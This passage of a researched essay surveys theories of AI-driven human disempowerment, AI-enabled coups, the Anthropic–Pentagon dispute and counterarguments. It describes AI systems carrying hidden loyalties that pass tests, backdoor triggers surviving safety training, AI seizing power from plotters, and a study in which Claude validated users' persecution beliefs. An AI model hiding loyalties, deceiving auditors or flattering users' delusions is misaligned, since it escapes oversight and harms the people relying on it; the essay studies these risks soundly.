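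The most unusual proposal is to give every citizen a piece of a cryptographic key that the AI needs to carry out an order. Only thousands or millions of citizens acting together could block an order. This would give people without jobs something like the power to strike. The author did not know how to build such a system and doubted that it could extend beyond one country.

### Gradual disempowerment

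In *Gradual Disempowerment* (January 2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues give less weight to who owns the machines. They argue that people could lose their influence step by step as AI replaces them, without any AI rebelling or anyone seizing power. Later that year they presented a version of the paper, *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference.

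Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two ways in which people keep large institutions working for them. Explicit control is deliberate, as when people vote, strike or choose what to buy. Implicit alignment arises because institutions need people to operate, and so have to keep them reasonably healthy, skilled and cooperative. A city might run early buses because passengers vote, which is explicit control. It might also run them because hospitals and offices cannot open until the cleaners arrive, which would be true even if the cleaners had no vote. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that implicit alignment has the greater effect, and that people overlook it because nobody has ever lived without it.

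People influence the economy mostly by earning wages and spending them, and household spending makes up about 70 per cent of American output. Competition would push firms to use AI that can work around the clock and be copied at will, especially as employers pay payroll taxes and follow safety rules for people but not for software. Expectations could speed this up. A student who thinks machines will soon translate everything may decide not to spend five years learning Japanese, and the resulting shortage of translators would give firms another reason to use machines.

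The paper distinguishes relative from absolute disempowerment. Suppose people's incomes grow by 3 per cent a year while the whole economy grows by 20 per cent. After thirty years people are more than twice as rich, but their share of the economy has fallen from nearly all of it to about 1 per cent. Many people might not notice this relative disempowerment. It becomes absolute if machine industries bid up the price of land and energy until people cannot afford necessities, as Moravec feared. People might go hungry while still enjoying marvellous virtual worlds, because entertainment could stay cheap.

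The argument about culture is more speculative. Ideas and customs have always needed people to pass them on, so a belief that destroyed its followers tended to die out with them. If AI systems also wrote, recommended and responded to cultural works, harmful ideas might spread without that limit. Kulveit and colleagues mention Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile personality that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users shared its outbursts, the press reported them, and the text ended up in the training data of later models, some of which readily imitate it. But Sydney did little harm and spread because people found it fascinating, so it is weak evidence that culture could develop independently of human tastes.

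The paper examines the state's tax revenue, security apparatus and legal system. It argues that a government that drew its tax revenue from AI would have less reason to make its citizens productive, which is very close to the intelligence curse argument.

A government depends on its people to serve as soldiers and police, who can refuse orders or change sides, as the Petrograd garrison did in 1917. AI could replace many of them and detect protest movements before they grow. According to the paper, even the worst regimes behind past atrocities relied on people, which put some limit on what those regimes could do.

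Officials, judges and juries also use discretion in applying laws. If AI drafted most legislation and decided most cases, the law could become so complex that nobody could use it without an AI. Elections might continue, but politicians would ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to word them and what the existing law meant.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that influence between these institutions can do harm as well as good. Tobacco companies, for example, spent decades using their money to shape both regulation and public attitudes. People usually hope that one institution will correct another, as when a government taxes companies or public opinion restrains a government, but a remedy can also move the problem somewhere else. If the state taxes AI companies and supports everyone, it replaces lost income, but people who once funded the state now depend on it.

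David Duvenaud, a computer scientist and co-author of the paper, said in an interview with 80,000 Hours that if a universal basic income were people's only income, they could get ahead only by persuading the government to give their group more, and many might become full-time activists. He said they might also have to compete with virtual beings that seemed more sympathetic and cost far less to support.

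### Whether owners and leaders would lose control too

Drago and Laine expect people to run the powerful organisations, at least for a while, with the owners gaining enormously while most of humanity loses. In their worst case, humanity dies out because growing AI brings more money and power than making people prosperous, but their theory does not depend on this outcome. Kulveit and colleagues consider it a real possibility that everyone, including shareholders and presidents, loses power to AI systems that still follow instructions.

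80,000 Hours' *Gradual disempowerment* describes how even the people who benefit first from AI could lose power. In its scenario, a financial firm with AI traders beats its rivals and a politician with AI advisers wins elections, so others copy them. Years later, a corporate board overrules its AI, and the share price collapses because the AI had the better strategy. Officials no longer understand the systems behind public services well enough to change them. These leaders still have their authority, but using it now does too much harm.

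A LessWrong commenter on *Gradual Disempowerment* found the argument that power will become concentrated more robust than the argument that everyone will lose it. There are good reasons to agree, since rich and powerful people work hard to stay that way and an obedient AI would be easier to dismiss than a chief executive. Owners could lose control of obedient systems if anyone who stopped to check them fell behind competitors. That could happen in financial trading or war, where delays are damaging, but a company with no close rival would have time to check. Concentrated control of AI therefore somewhat reduces the risk that everyone loses power, because having fewer people in control means less competitive pressure to hand over decisions.

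Ownership might prove to be a weak form of control. On the Future of Life Institute's *How Humans Could Lose Power Without an AI Takeover (with David Duvenaud)*, Duvenaud discussed how property rights could erode, which would leave owners exposed as well. Even if owners kept control, that would do little to protect people who own almost nothing.

### What would count as early evidence

Drago and Laine say the curse is taking hold when ordinary countries start to rely on taxes on AI companies much as oil producers rely on oil. Oil supplies about 30 per cent of Norway's revenue and 75 per cent of Saudi Arabia's. By comparison, corporate taxes supplied 11.5 per cent of revenue in 2022 in the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries.

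This measure is easy to check, but it tracks governments' temptation to neglect their citizens rather than the resulting harm. Norway and Congo get roughly the same share of their revenue from resources, yet their citizens live very different lives. A better test would also track what governments do next. If AI taxes rose to 40 per cent of revenue and governments then cut schooling and health care for people of working age, the theory would gain considerable support. If they maintained that spending for decades, it would lose some.

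Kulveit and colleagues want to measure AI's share of national income separately from the shares of labour and capital. They would also track how many major company decisions AI makes, how much money it spends unsupervised, and how much popular culture people still create. For politics, they suggest tracking the complexity of legislation, the use of AI in courts and security forces, and how well voting still changes policy. Some of these signs would be ambiguous. Legislation, for example, had grown longer and more complicated in many countries long before AI could draft it.

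*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations that people had with Anthropic's chatbot Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025. It looked for conversations that could lead users to hold false beliefs, make value judgements that were not really their own, or act against their values. This is related to the evidence called for above, but it measures something different. Two of the paper's four authors, Raymond Douglas and Duvenaud, also worked on the gradual disempowerment paper.

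One AI model filtered out irrelevant conversations and a stronger one rated the risk in the rest from none to severe. A severe risk of distorting the user's view of reality appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. In some of these, Claude confirmed elaborate stories about surveillance and persecution. Signs that users had adopted distorted beliefs, for example by acting on them, appeared in 0.048 per cent of conversations. Signs that users had acted against their own values appeared in 0.018 per cent, and some users regretted sending personal messages that Claude had written for them. Moderate or severe risks appeared in around 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, compared with under 1 per cent of those about software.

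These rates are rough. The model's ratings were within one level of a human's in over 95 per cent of test cases, but the scale has only four levels, so a model can meet that standard and still confuse moderate with severe. The true number of harmed users could be higher, since people who regret following advice may never return to say so. Among conversations that users chose to rate, moderate and severe risks became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers could not tell whether Claude, its users or the kind of people who left ratings had changed. Users also rated the risky conversations more favourably than average.

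The study concerns individuals because Sharma and colleagues define disempowerment by whether people see their situation accurately and act on their own values, however limited their options. By this standard, a prisoner can be empowered. So can someone who has lost both job and vote to machines, as long as that person understands what happened. An influential minister who lets a chatbot choose her policies might count as disempowered.

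Sharma and colleagues suggest a connection with the larger theory. If people who work with AI outcompete those who work alone, but their work with AI reflects their values less faithfully, important work could drift away from what people want before AI replaces anyone. Their data do not test this because they don't include who won contracts or elections.

### Whether people would resist

Kulveit and colleagues describe a long decline that people mostly fail to stop. Jedlička (2026), of the Czech Academy of Sciences, argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* that this poorly describes how societies respond to new technology. He objects that every feedback loop in the theory makes the decline worse. He also thinks the public are only onlookers in the theory, although English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812 and farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s.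 In 2023, American screenwriters went on strike partly to win rules on AI.

Jedlička expects AI to divide societies. People whose jobs and investments depend on it might defend it, while those it has displaced might form movements against it. He also expects countries to diverge, because the European Union has stricter AI laws and stronger job protection than the United States, and the Communist Party controls both deployment and public debate in China. The reaction could come before very powerful AI exists. He calls this a "social singularity", a point at which people's expectations of such AI provoke a response strong enough to change or stop AI's development.

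*Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) uses a small simulation to model governments that attend to visible crises and neglect slower problems. In the model, the decline in people's capacity to govern becomes irreversible after 15 to 20 years, or after 25 to 35 years with standard safeguards. These timescales depend on how strong Sahoo assumed the feedback to be, so the simulation shows what the theory implies but does not show that the theory is true.

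Jedlička's criticism is partly unfair, because Kulveit and colleagues do consider whether institutions would check one another, and they give reasons to expect those checks to fail. Jedlička's historical examples are also mixed. The machine-breakers did not stop industrialisation, and he admits that their direct impact was often short-lived. He also concedes that authorities might crush a revolt and emerge stronger, and that events could follow the gradual path for a long time before any unrest.

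His examples show that timing matters. The screenwriters could win concessions because the studios still needed them. A similar strike would achieve little once AI could write scripts that audiences liked as much. Resistance is therefore a serious objection to the claim that people will drift into powerlessness, provided they act while others still depend on them. The theory's most worrying feature is that people may feel the least need to resist when they are best able to, because the early stages may bring rising incomes and better services.

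### Whether AI would warn people

Another objection, listed by 80,000 Hours, is that AI would help people avoid gradual disempowerment. If AI systems are honest and do what their users want, people could ask them where society is heading and what to do about it. A reader commenting on *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, a 2025 essay by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, argued that AI which reliably accepts human correction would address the problem fairly directly. The reader said that Kulveit and colleagues disagree, probably because they expect people to lose influence even if everyone had an AI that represented them faithfully.

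Advice helps most when people are making a mistake, but many steps in the theory make sense for whoever takes them. An honest AI might correctly tell the head of a company that replacing her staff will save the firm, and that everyone will be worse off if all firms do the same. She might still replace her staff. Citizens could have excellent advisers and still have nothing to bargain with. An AI that obeyed the law might also refuse to help people force reforms on a government that had stopped listening to them.

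Even so, good advice could change what people do early on, while they still have votes and jobs. AI might also help large groups reach agreements and check that everyone keeps to them. In The Intelligence Curse, Drago and Laine welcome this possibility but expect AI to replace workers before these tools, and institutions that can use them, are ready. Kulveit and colleagues themselves recommend developing AI delegates to act for individuals, so they disagree with the optimists mostly about whether such help would be enough and come in time.

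### Whether a state could choose to go on needing people

A government that understood these theories might decide to stay dependent on its citizens. It could keep human soldiers and judges, and tax AI heavily enough to make employing people worthwhile. Both pairs of researchers and their colleagues take this option seriously but doubt that it would last.

In The Intelligence Curse, Drago and Laine borrow an argument from the political scientist Morgan MacInnes and colleagues that states can only keep structures that let them compete with other states. Scarce bronze weapons gave power to small elites who fought from chariots, but power spread more widely when iron, which was common, made it possible to arm large numbers of ordinary men. If AI made it efficient to rule without the public's help, countries that refused to do so might fall behind. Drago and Laine apply the same reasoning to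 a basic income funded by taxing AI, which could put a generous country at a disadvantage.

Kulveit and colleagues agree that the countries whose people had the least influence might end up with the strongest economies, and they see limits on AI mostly as a way to gain time. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, Mowshowitz thinks that stopping people from using AI would be much harder than agreeing to pause its development, because every firm and government would have its own reasons to use it.

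Competition between states is less strict than this suggests. Rich countries spend roughly 8 per cent of national income on public pensions, which go mainly to people who no longer work, and this spending has not led rivals to conquer them. Costa Rica has survived without an army since 1948, though it has had American protection. A state can bear a fixed disadvantage of this kind for generations.

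A cost that slows growth is far more dangerous. If a country that keeps people in charge grows by 5 per cent a year and a fully automated rival of the same initial size grows by 20 per cent, the rival will be nearly four times as large after ten years. So the objection succeeds if human involvement costs a fairly steady share of output, but is much weaker if human involvement slows growth. A government could reduce the cost by requiring people only in the few positions that matter most for power, such as military command and the courts, and automating the rest. Rivals could agree to that more easily than to a general limit on automation, though each would still need a way to check that the other's officers were really giving the orders.

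## A small group taking power with AI

People could also lose their power because somebody set out to take it. In *AI-enabled coups*, published by the research organisation Forethought in April 2025, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that anyone seizing a country has always needed many helpers, and that advanced AI could do the helpers' work. Gradual disempowerment can happen without anyone planning it, but it could make a coup easier, because citizens who had already lost their jobs and influence would have fewer means to resist.

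### Three ways AI could help a coup

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar use "coup" broadly, to cover an elected president who illegally holds on to power as well as a general or the head of an AI company who seizes it. They identify three dangers.

An AI workforce could be loyal to a single leader. A president who wants to cancel an election needs officials to draft the orders, police to close the polling stations and soldiers to deal with the protests. Some of them would refuse, and others would talk to journalists. If AI systems did these jobs and obeyed the president even when that meant breaking the law, nobody would be left to refuse. The president might not have to hide the switch to AI, since it would be easy to defend as a way to make government more efficient.

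A second danger is hidden loyalty. An AI system might pass its tests and do its job well while secretly serving one person or a small group. 80,000 Hours' profile on power concentration, also by Hadshar, adds that such a system might pass its loyalty on to later models it helped to build. Tampering at one company could then affect a ministry or an army years later. An older 80,000 Hours profile, *AI-enabled power grabs*, cites an experiment in which Anthropic researchers trained models to behave normally until a particular trigger appeared. Standard safety training did not reliably remove the hidden behaviour. But a loyalty that guided a system through years of varied work would be much harder to build than a response to a trigger.

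The last danger is that exclusive access to the strongest models could let a few people plan, hack and design weapons far better than anyone trying to stop them.

### From a lead in AI to control of a country

Hadshar's profile connects power grabs with some people growing so rich that they can ignore institutions, and with interference in what everyone else knows and believes. It illustrates the combination with an invented company, Apex AI, which automates AI research in 2029. The American government, fearing China, puts all AI development under a council of nine. Apex gets three of the seats and supplies the council's AI advisers. By 2032 AI companies pay most federal taxes. The president tries to block a merger that would give one firm 60 per cent of the computing power used for AI, but gives up when the council's economic models predict collapse and a Chinese victory. Citizens' own AI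 advisers, most of which come from the two merging companies, tell anyone who asks that the merger serves the national interest.

By 2035 the executives could seize the council openly but don't need to. The story depends heavily on the assumption that nobody outside the two companies has an AI good enough to notice that the advice is biased. A president who could get a second opinion from an equally capable rival AI might have blocked the merger. 80,000 Hours says that interference with people's understanding is the least studied of the three processes, and that human defences against manipulation may turn out to be quite good.

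A company with a lead in AI would have to keep it for a long time, or grow extremely fast, to dominate the world economy. Suppose a company earns 1 per cent of the world's income and grows by 50 per cent a year, while everyone else grows by 3 per cent. Its income would match that of the rest of the world combined after about twelve years, and would reach 99 per cent of the total after another twelve. If rivals caught up after two years and the company then grew no faster than they did, it would be left with about 2 per cent of the world's income.

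Income does not automatically bring control of armed force either. Mikhail Khodorkovsky was the richest man in Russia when the government arrested him in 2003. He spent ten years in prison, and the state broke up his oil company. An AI company would be just as vulnerable to the state, because its data centres are in known places and depend on the public electricity supply. To resist a government, it would need its own armed machines, or control over the government's, before the government became alarmed.

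A head of government can skip most of this chain. Presidents and prime ministers already command armed forces and do not have to outgrow the world economy first. They lack a guarantee that the people under them will obey, and loyal AI would supply it. This makes political leaders the more plausible danger in the near term, although much of the discussion is about companies.

### Soldiers who refuse

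A coup can succeed with very few soldiers. Park Chung-hee took power in South Korea in 1961 with about 3,500 men, when the country's army had around 600,000. He succeeded because most of the others did nothing. But a ruler facing large crowds needs troops to act, and they sometimes refuse.

The political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan studied such confrontations in *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011). They collected 323 campaigns from 1900 to 2006, each with at least 1,000 participants, that tried to overthrow a government, expel an occupier or break away from a state. They classified each campaign as mainly violent or mainly nonviolent, and counted it as a success only if it achieved its full aim within a year of its peak and had clearly contributed to the result. By that standard, 53 per cent of nonviolent campaigns succeeded, compared with 26 per cent of violent ones.

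One reason they give is that soldiers and police find it harder to shoot at unarmed crowds, which may include their relatives and neighbours. The largest nonviolent campaigns had roughly a 60 per cent chance of causing defections in the security forces, and campaigns that caused defections were more likely to win.

These figures probably overstate how much defection achieves by itself. Soldiers change sides when a government already looks likely to fall, so defection is partly a result of a movement's success. The data also leave out movements that the police crushed before they reached 1,000 people. The advantage may be shrinking too. Chenoweth reported in 2020 that fewer than 34 per cent of nonviolent campaigns had succeeded since 2010, and this fall came while governments still relied on human police.

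East Germany shows how many different people can interrupt an order to suppress a protest. On 9 October 1989 about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig. The state had assembled some 8,000 police, soldiers and militiamen there, and hospitals had prepared for casualties. Some militiamen never reported for duty. Three local Communist Party secretaries joined the conductor Kurt Masur in a public appeal for calm. The acting party chief in the city, Helmut Hackenberg, rang Berlin for instructions, got no clear answer in time and told his forces to hold back. A month later the Berlin Wall opened. Soviet troops had stayed in their barracks throughout, which made repression much riskier for the East German leaders than it had been in 1953.

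Four months before Leipzig, Major General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing. His superiors replaced him, and the army killed at least hundreds of people. Refusal protects the public only if so many people refuse that the ruler cannot replace them.

### What automated forces would change

Automated forces would have no relatives in the crowd, so a commander would not have to worry that they would stay at home, as the Leipzig militiamen did. They would also lack the variety that makes human armies unreliable. If thousands of drones ran the same software, they would probably all obey an order or all refuse it.

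That uniformity could help the public. An army of machines built to reject illegal orders might be safer than a human one, because nobody could replace a general who refused, as Xu Qinxian did, with a more willing one. That would depend on who wrote the machines' instructions and who could change them. The power to refuse would pass from many thousands of soldiers to a few engineers, officers and suppliers.

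An automated army would still need technicians, spare parts and electricity for a long time, and human units might fight it. But a ruler would not have to automate everything, so a takeover could come well before machines replaced most soldiers. Park's 3,500 men were enough because the rest of the army stood aside, and a few thousand reliable machines might persuade human soldiers to do the same.

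80,000 Hours argues that a regime of this kind could also last much longer than earlier ones. AI systems could keep carrying out a dictator's wishes after the dictator's death. A regime that ruled the whole world would also have no neighbour to invade it. A Vietnamese invasion drove out the Khmer Rouge, who had murdered about a quarter of Cambodia's people between 1975 and 1979.

How such rulers would treat everyone else is less certain. Leaders with nothing to fear would have less reason to censor people or torture dissidents. 80,000 Hours accepts this but doubts that it would protect people, since anyone willing to seize power by force is likely to have other bad traits.

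### The Pentagon and Anthropic

If soldiers can no longer refuse, the companies that supply the AI might refuse instead. In early 2026, Anthropic refused to let the US Defense Department use its Claude models for two purposes.

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon signed an agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that existing law had not been written for the kind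 of surveillance AI makes possible.

On 24 February the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic three days to agree to supply Claude without its usage restrictions. If it refused, he would either declare it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to force it to comply. These threats were inconsistent, since one treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the other treated it as essential. Anthropic still refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that defence contractors could do no business with it, even business unrelated to the military.

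Anthropic sued in two courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the measures on 26 March (Mondaq, *Federal Court Rules Government's Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation*). On 27 August she ruled that the government had illegally punished the company for criticising it, but noted that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

On 25 September, the appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a separate designation made under a different law. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports the majority's view that the Pentagon could reasonably fear Anthropic would design Claude to block tasks the military thought it had paid for. The judges did not doubt the company's good intentions but considered them irrelevant. Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic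 as supply chain risk* quotes the dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, who thought the law did not cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions".

The legal dispute was still open in late November 2026. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the court to grant the request because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

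In practice the Pentagon had already moved away from Anthropic. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) described a fast-tracked switch to other suppliers. On 20 November Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said in an interview that the Pentagon was not using Claude for "war activities" (quoted in Freedom Bunker, *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026).

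So Anthropic kept control of its own product but could not control how the state used other companies' products. Even its control over Claude was weak while the contract lasted. Judge Lin found that the ban on the two uses was purely contractual, and that Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used Claude or enforce the ban technically. Freedom Bunker, citing CNBC, reports that the military used the company's models in the Iran war after the talks had collapsed.

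The government's power had limits too. Anthropic says the exclusion lost it billions of dollars in business, but it still raised $81.3 billion when it listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. A smaller company with fewer private customers might have given in.

The terms other suppliers set matter more than any single developer's refusal. Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that OpenAI says its Pentagon contracts forbid mass domestic surveillance and the use of its technology to direct autonomous weapons. If every leading developer held to such terms, the Pentagon would find it much harder to replace one that refused, though it could still build its own systems or adapt models that anyone can download.

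There is also a good argument for the Pentagon's position. Voters can remove a government but not the head of an AI company, and a company able to switch off an army's software would hold the kind of power that Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar fear. The dispute shows how a government treats a supplier that sets conditions, but nobody in it ordered a coup, so it is little evidence of what suppliers would do if a president asked them to help cancel an election.

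### What could stop a seizure

Rival companies and countries are probably the strongest obstacle to anyone who wants to rule the world. Powerful people have the most to lose if someone else takes control, and they would have capable AI of their own, especially while freely available models stay fairly close behind the best. Rivals offer much less protection against a takeover of a single country. Foreign governments rarely invade to restore another nation's democracy, and a president who controlled the police could deal with domestic companies one by one.

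Courts and parliaments can act quickly, but they need people to carry out their decisions. In December 2024 President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Lawmakers got into the building, some by climbing the fence, and voted the decree down within hours. The constitutional court removed Yoon from office four months later. The vote was possible because many soldiers were reluctant to use force against politicians and the crowd. Machines ordered to clear the chamber might have done so before lawmakers could vote.

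A hidden loyalty would be especially hard to keep secret, because engineers would have to plant it in a system that their colleagues inspect every day, and one of them could go to the press. As AI does more of the work of building AI, fewer people would be able to notice. A leader who openly demanded obedient systems would not need secrecy.

Plotters might also hesitate to trust AI. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups* argued that someone who used AI to seize power would have to rely on it completely, with no people left to keep it in check, and could easily lose that power to the AI. This risk ought to deter a careful plotter, but many plotters in history have been careless. If the commenter is right, a failed attempt might leave everyone under the control of an AI instead of a dictator.

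### Safeguards and their limits

The most direct safeguard is to build AI that puts the law above its operator and so would refuse to help with a coup, as a conscientious officer might. This safeguard would work best against a plain order to arrest the opposition, and less well against a leader who changes the law first. In March 1933 the German parliament voted to let Hitler's cabinet make laws without it, after his government had arrested the Communist deputies and stormtroopers had surrounded the building. A law-abiding AI might have treated the decrees that followed as valid. The Anthropic dispute raises a milder form of the same problem, because "all lawful uses" permits anything that legislators have not yet forbidden. Anyone who can retrain the AI can also remove the safeguard.

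Auditors could examine AI systems for hidden loyalties before a government or an army used them. In 2025 Anthropic researchers gave a model a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. Three succeeded, and the team that failed was the only one without access to the model's inner workings or training data. Outside auditors would therefore need access that companies and armies do not like to give. They would also need to repeat the audit whenever someone changed the model, and anyone planting a real loyalty would try much harder to hide it than the researchers did.

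A military AI could also require several independent people to approve any extreme action. Such a rule can still leave a leader unchecked, as in the American nuclear system, where two officers must act together to launch a missile from a silo but the president alone can give the order. Requiring several approvals would restrain a president only if some of the approvers did not owe their jobs to the president, and if the machines could not be switched to a mode that skipped the check. Armies will resist anything that slows them down in a war, so the rule would have a better chance of being adopted if it applied only to the use of force at home, where a few minutes' delay rarely means losing a battle.

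80,000 Hours also recommends giving legislatures and auditors access to the strongest models, protecting whistleblowers and building data centres in several democracies. Each measure spreads power, but not always evenly. A government that inspects AI companies closely can stop their executives from planning a coup, but it also learns how to control the systems a coup would need. Sharing very capable models widely could spread power too far, by helping terrorists make biological weapons.

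## The case that people would stay secure

Most people would end up at the mercy of a few controllers only if AI replaces them, control of AI stays with a few, and those few are unwilling to support everyone else. Optimists have challenged each of these conditions. If they are right about even one, that might be enough to rule out mass death, but some of their arguments, even if correct, would mean that people are safe but powerless.

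### Slow adoption and human oversight

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, doubt that AI will replace people quickly. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) they compare it to electricity and the internet, which took decades to change almost everything. New methods can appear within months, but turning them into products takes longer, and organisations take longer still to change how they work.

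Those who argue that people would stay secure cite electric power as one of their main precedents. Thomas Edison opened his first power station in 1882, yet factories gained little from electricity for nearly forty years. At first, owners replaced the steam engine with a large motor and left the machines where they were. The big gains came only after they gave each machine its own motor, rearranged the building and trained workers for the new layout.

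Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes are dangerous. Epic, an American maker of hospital record-keeping software, sold a tool for predicting sepsis that had done well in the company's own tests. In use, it missed two-thirds of cases and gave doctors many false alarms. A hospital with that experience will want a lot of evidence before it lets software make decisions.

Those who expect people to stay secure also expect them to stay in charge. As machines take over tasks, they argue, more jobs will consist of telling AI what to do, checking its work and stopping it when it goes wrong. Companies have commercial reasons to keep such checks. For example, California suspended the permits of the robotaxi firm Cruise in 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. General Motors, which owned Cruise, stopped funding the robotaxis a year later.

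If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, most people will have work for decades and keep their leverage as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. That would protect them from both pacified dependence and elimination. But the argument does not cover strong AGI deployed in the near future. In November 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote an article with the forecasters behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI soon automates its own development. Both sides agreed that such AGI would not be a normal technology, although AI would be one until strong AGI arrived.

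AI has improved quickly since then. *Open-weight models*, a page by the research group Epoch AI, includes a test of how well models reason about photographs of half-assembled IKEA furniture. Scores rose from 28 to 80 per cent in ten months. This is compatible with the theory, because Narayanan and Kapoor are sceptical mainly about adoption, and answering questions about photographs of furniture is very different from working as a furniture fitter.

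A result Epoch published in October 2026 fits their argument less well. GLM-5.3, a Chinese model that anyone can download, built working attacks, for about $1,000 each, from Firefox security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users. Attackers can use a new capability at once while everyone else waits for the update, so slow adoption makes people less safe in this case. Armies can also adopt AI faster than hospitals. The Pentagon set out to replace Claude on its classified systems within about eight months of its quarrel with Anthropic. AI could therefore weaken people's leverage over the state long before it takes most of their jobs.

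Human oversight may also involve very few humans. Suppose an insurer replaces 1,000 claims handlers with software and keeps 20 of them to supervise it. People are still in charge, but the other 980 have lost their bargaining power unless they find other work. Economists have reasons to think they would, such as comparative advantage, the principle that people can earn a living by doing the work where machines' advantage over them is smallest. The decline that Kulveit and colleagues predict is itself slow, so slowness helps only if people use the time to act.

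### Whether a few companies could keep AI to themselves

Some analyses suggest that control of AI will concentrate. Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, argued that the most capable models tend towards natural monopoly, where one firm can supply the whole market more cheaply than several can. Training a model costs a great deal, but answering one more question costs very little. Narechania and Sitaraman (2024), in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, added that one or a few firms already dominate parts of the AI supply chain.

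Simon Goldstein, a philosopher, and Peter Salib, a legal scholar, argue in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* (2026) that a lead in AI does not last, because a rival can match the best model about six months later for much less than it cost to develop. OpenAI spent over $100 million training GPT-4, the best model of 2023. In late 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that it had trained a much better model, V3, for just over $5 million. Goldstein and Salib acknowledge that this figure leaves out earlier research, but anyone who repeats the training does not have to pay for that research.

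They give two reasons to expect this to continue. First, better techniques halve the cost of training about every eight months, so a model that costs $1 billion to train today would cost $125 million in two years and under $16 million in four. Second, performance rises slowly with computing power, so a rival with a much smaller budget ends up only somewhat behind.

People who make this case also do not expect the company with the most users to gain a growing lead over the rest. A social network becomes more useful as friends join it, but AI companies now improve their models largely by training them on problems with answers that a computer can check. For this training, they need good problems more than they need users' data.

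Goldstein and Salib describe what such an economy might look like in 2045. World output has grown by 10 per cent a year to $672 trillion, about six times its present level. Four AI companies have together automated 6 per cent of the economy and each have annual revenue of $10 trillion, but competition has cut their profit margins to 1 per cent, like those of American supermarkets. Each makes a profit of $100 billion a year, roughly what Google makes now, and nearly all the benefit goes to other people.

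Goldstein and Salib concede, though, that the gains could go to a company elsewhere in the supply chain, such as a chipmaker or a cloud provider, instead of to ordinary people. Their argument is also about prices and profits, and they describe the four companies as immensely powerful. A supplier that earns only 1 per cent on the software that directs the police could still build a hidden loyalty into it.

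### How far behind the free models are

People outside these companies can download some very capable models for free. Developers call these open-weight models, after the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January. The gap on its capability index was 8 points, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Seven months earlier, Epoch had estimated the lag at around three months.

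Other measurements are less encouraging. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on LessWrong, used 17 benchmarks to measure how long open models took to match closed models' scores. The lag was 4 to 6 months on tests with public questions and 8 to 10 months on tests with private ones, and it had grown on both since early 2025. Developers may have trained their open models on the public questions or very similar ones, which would make these models look better than they are. The private tests may understate open models' ability, because testers often run Chinese models through outside providers, whose faults can lower the scores. In October 2026 Epoch AI found a lag of 6 to 7 months in hacking ability, which would matter more than the average in a struggle for control of a country.

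The protection this gives depends on how fast AI is improving. A company six months ahead in a slow year has a slightly better product. If its AI were rapidly speeding up its own research, the same six months might be a decisive lead.

The supply of open models also depends on companies that could stop releasing them. Goldstein and Salib count Meta among the open developers, but Epoch's table lists Meta's 2026 model, Muse Spark, as available only through an online service. Most of the strongest open models now come from Chinese firms such as Moonshot, Z.ai and DeepSeek, and the Chinese government could order these firms to stop.

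People who copy a model still need machines to run it. Suppose a farming cooperative and a large company have the same model, but the cooperative can afford 100 chips and the company has a million. The company can run 10,000 times as many copies, and so do far more research, legal work or surveillance. It may also own robots, power stations and land, which no one can download. The free model would still be worth having because it could give the cooperative's members advice that the company had not tampered with, which the citizens in the Apex AI story mostly lacked.

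Governments and medium-sized companies would gain more from open models than households would. Brazil or Poland could buy enough chips to run a good model for its own ministries and army, which would make it less dependent on a firm in California. But dispersed control does not make ordinary people useful. Tractors replaced horses on American farms even though millions of competing owners controlled those farms.

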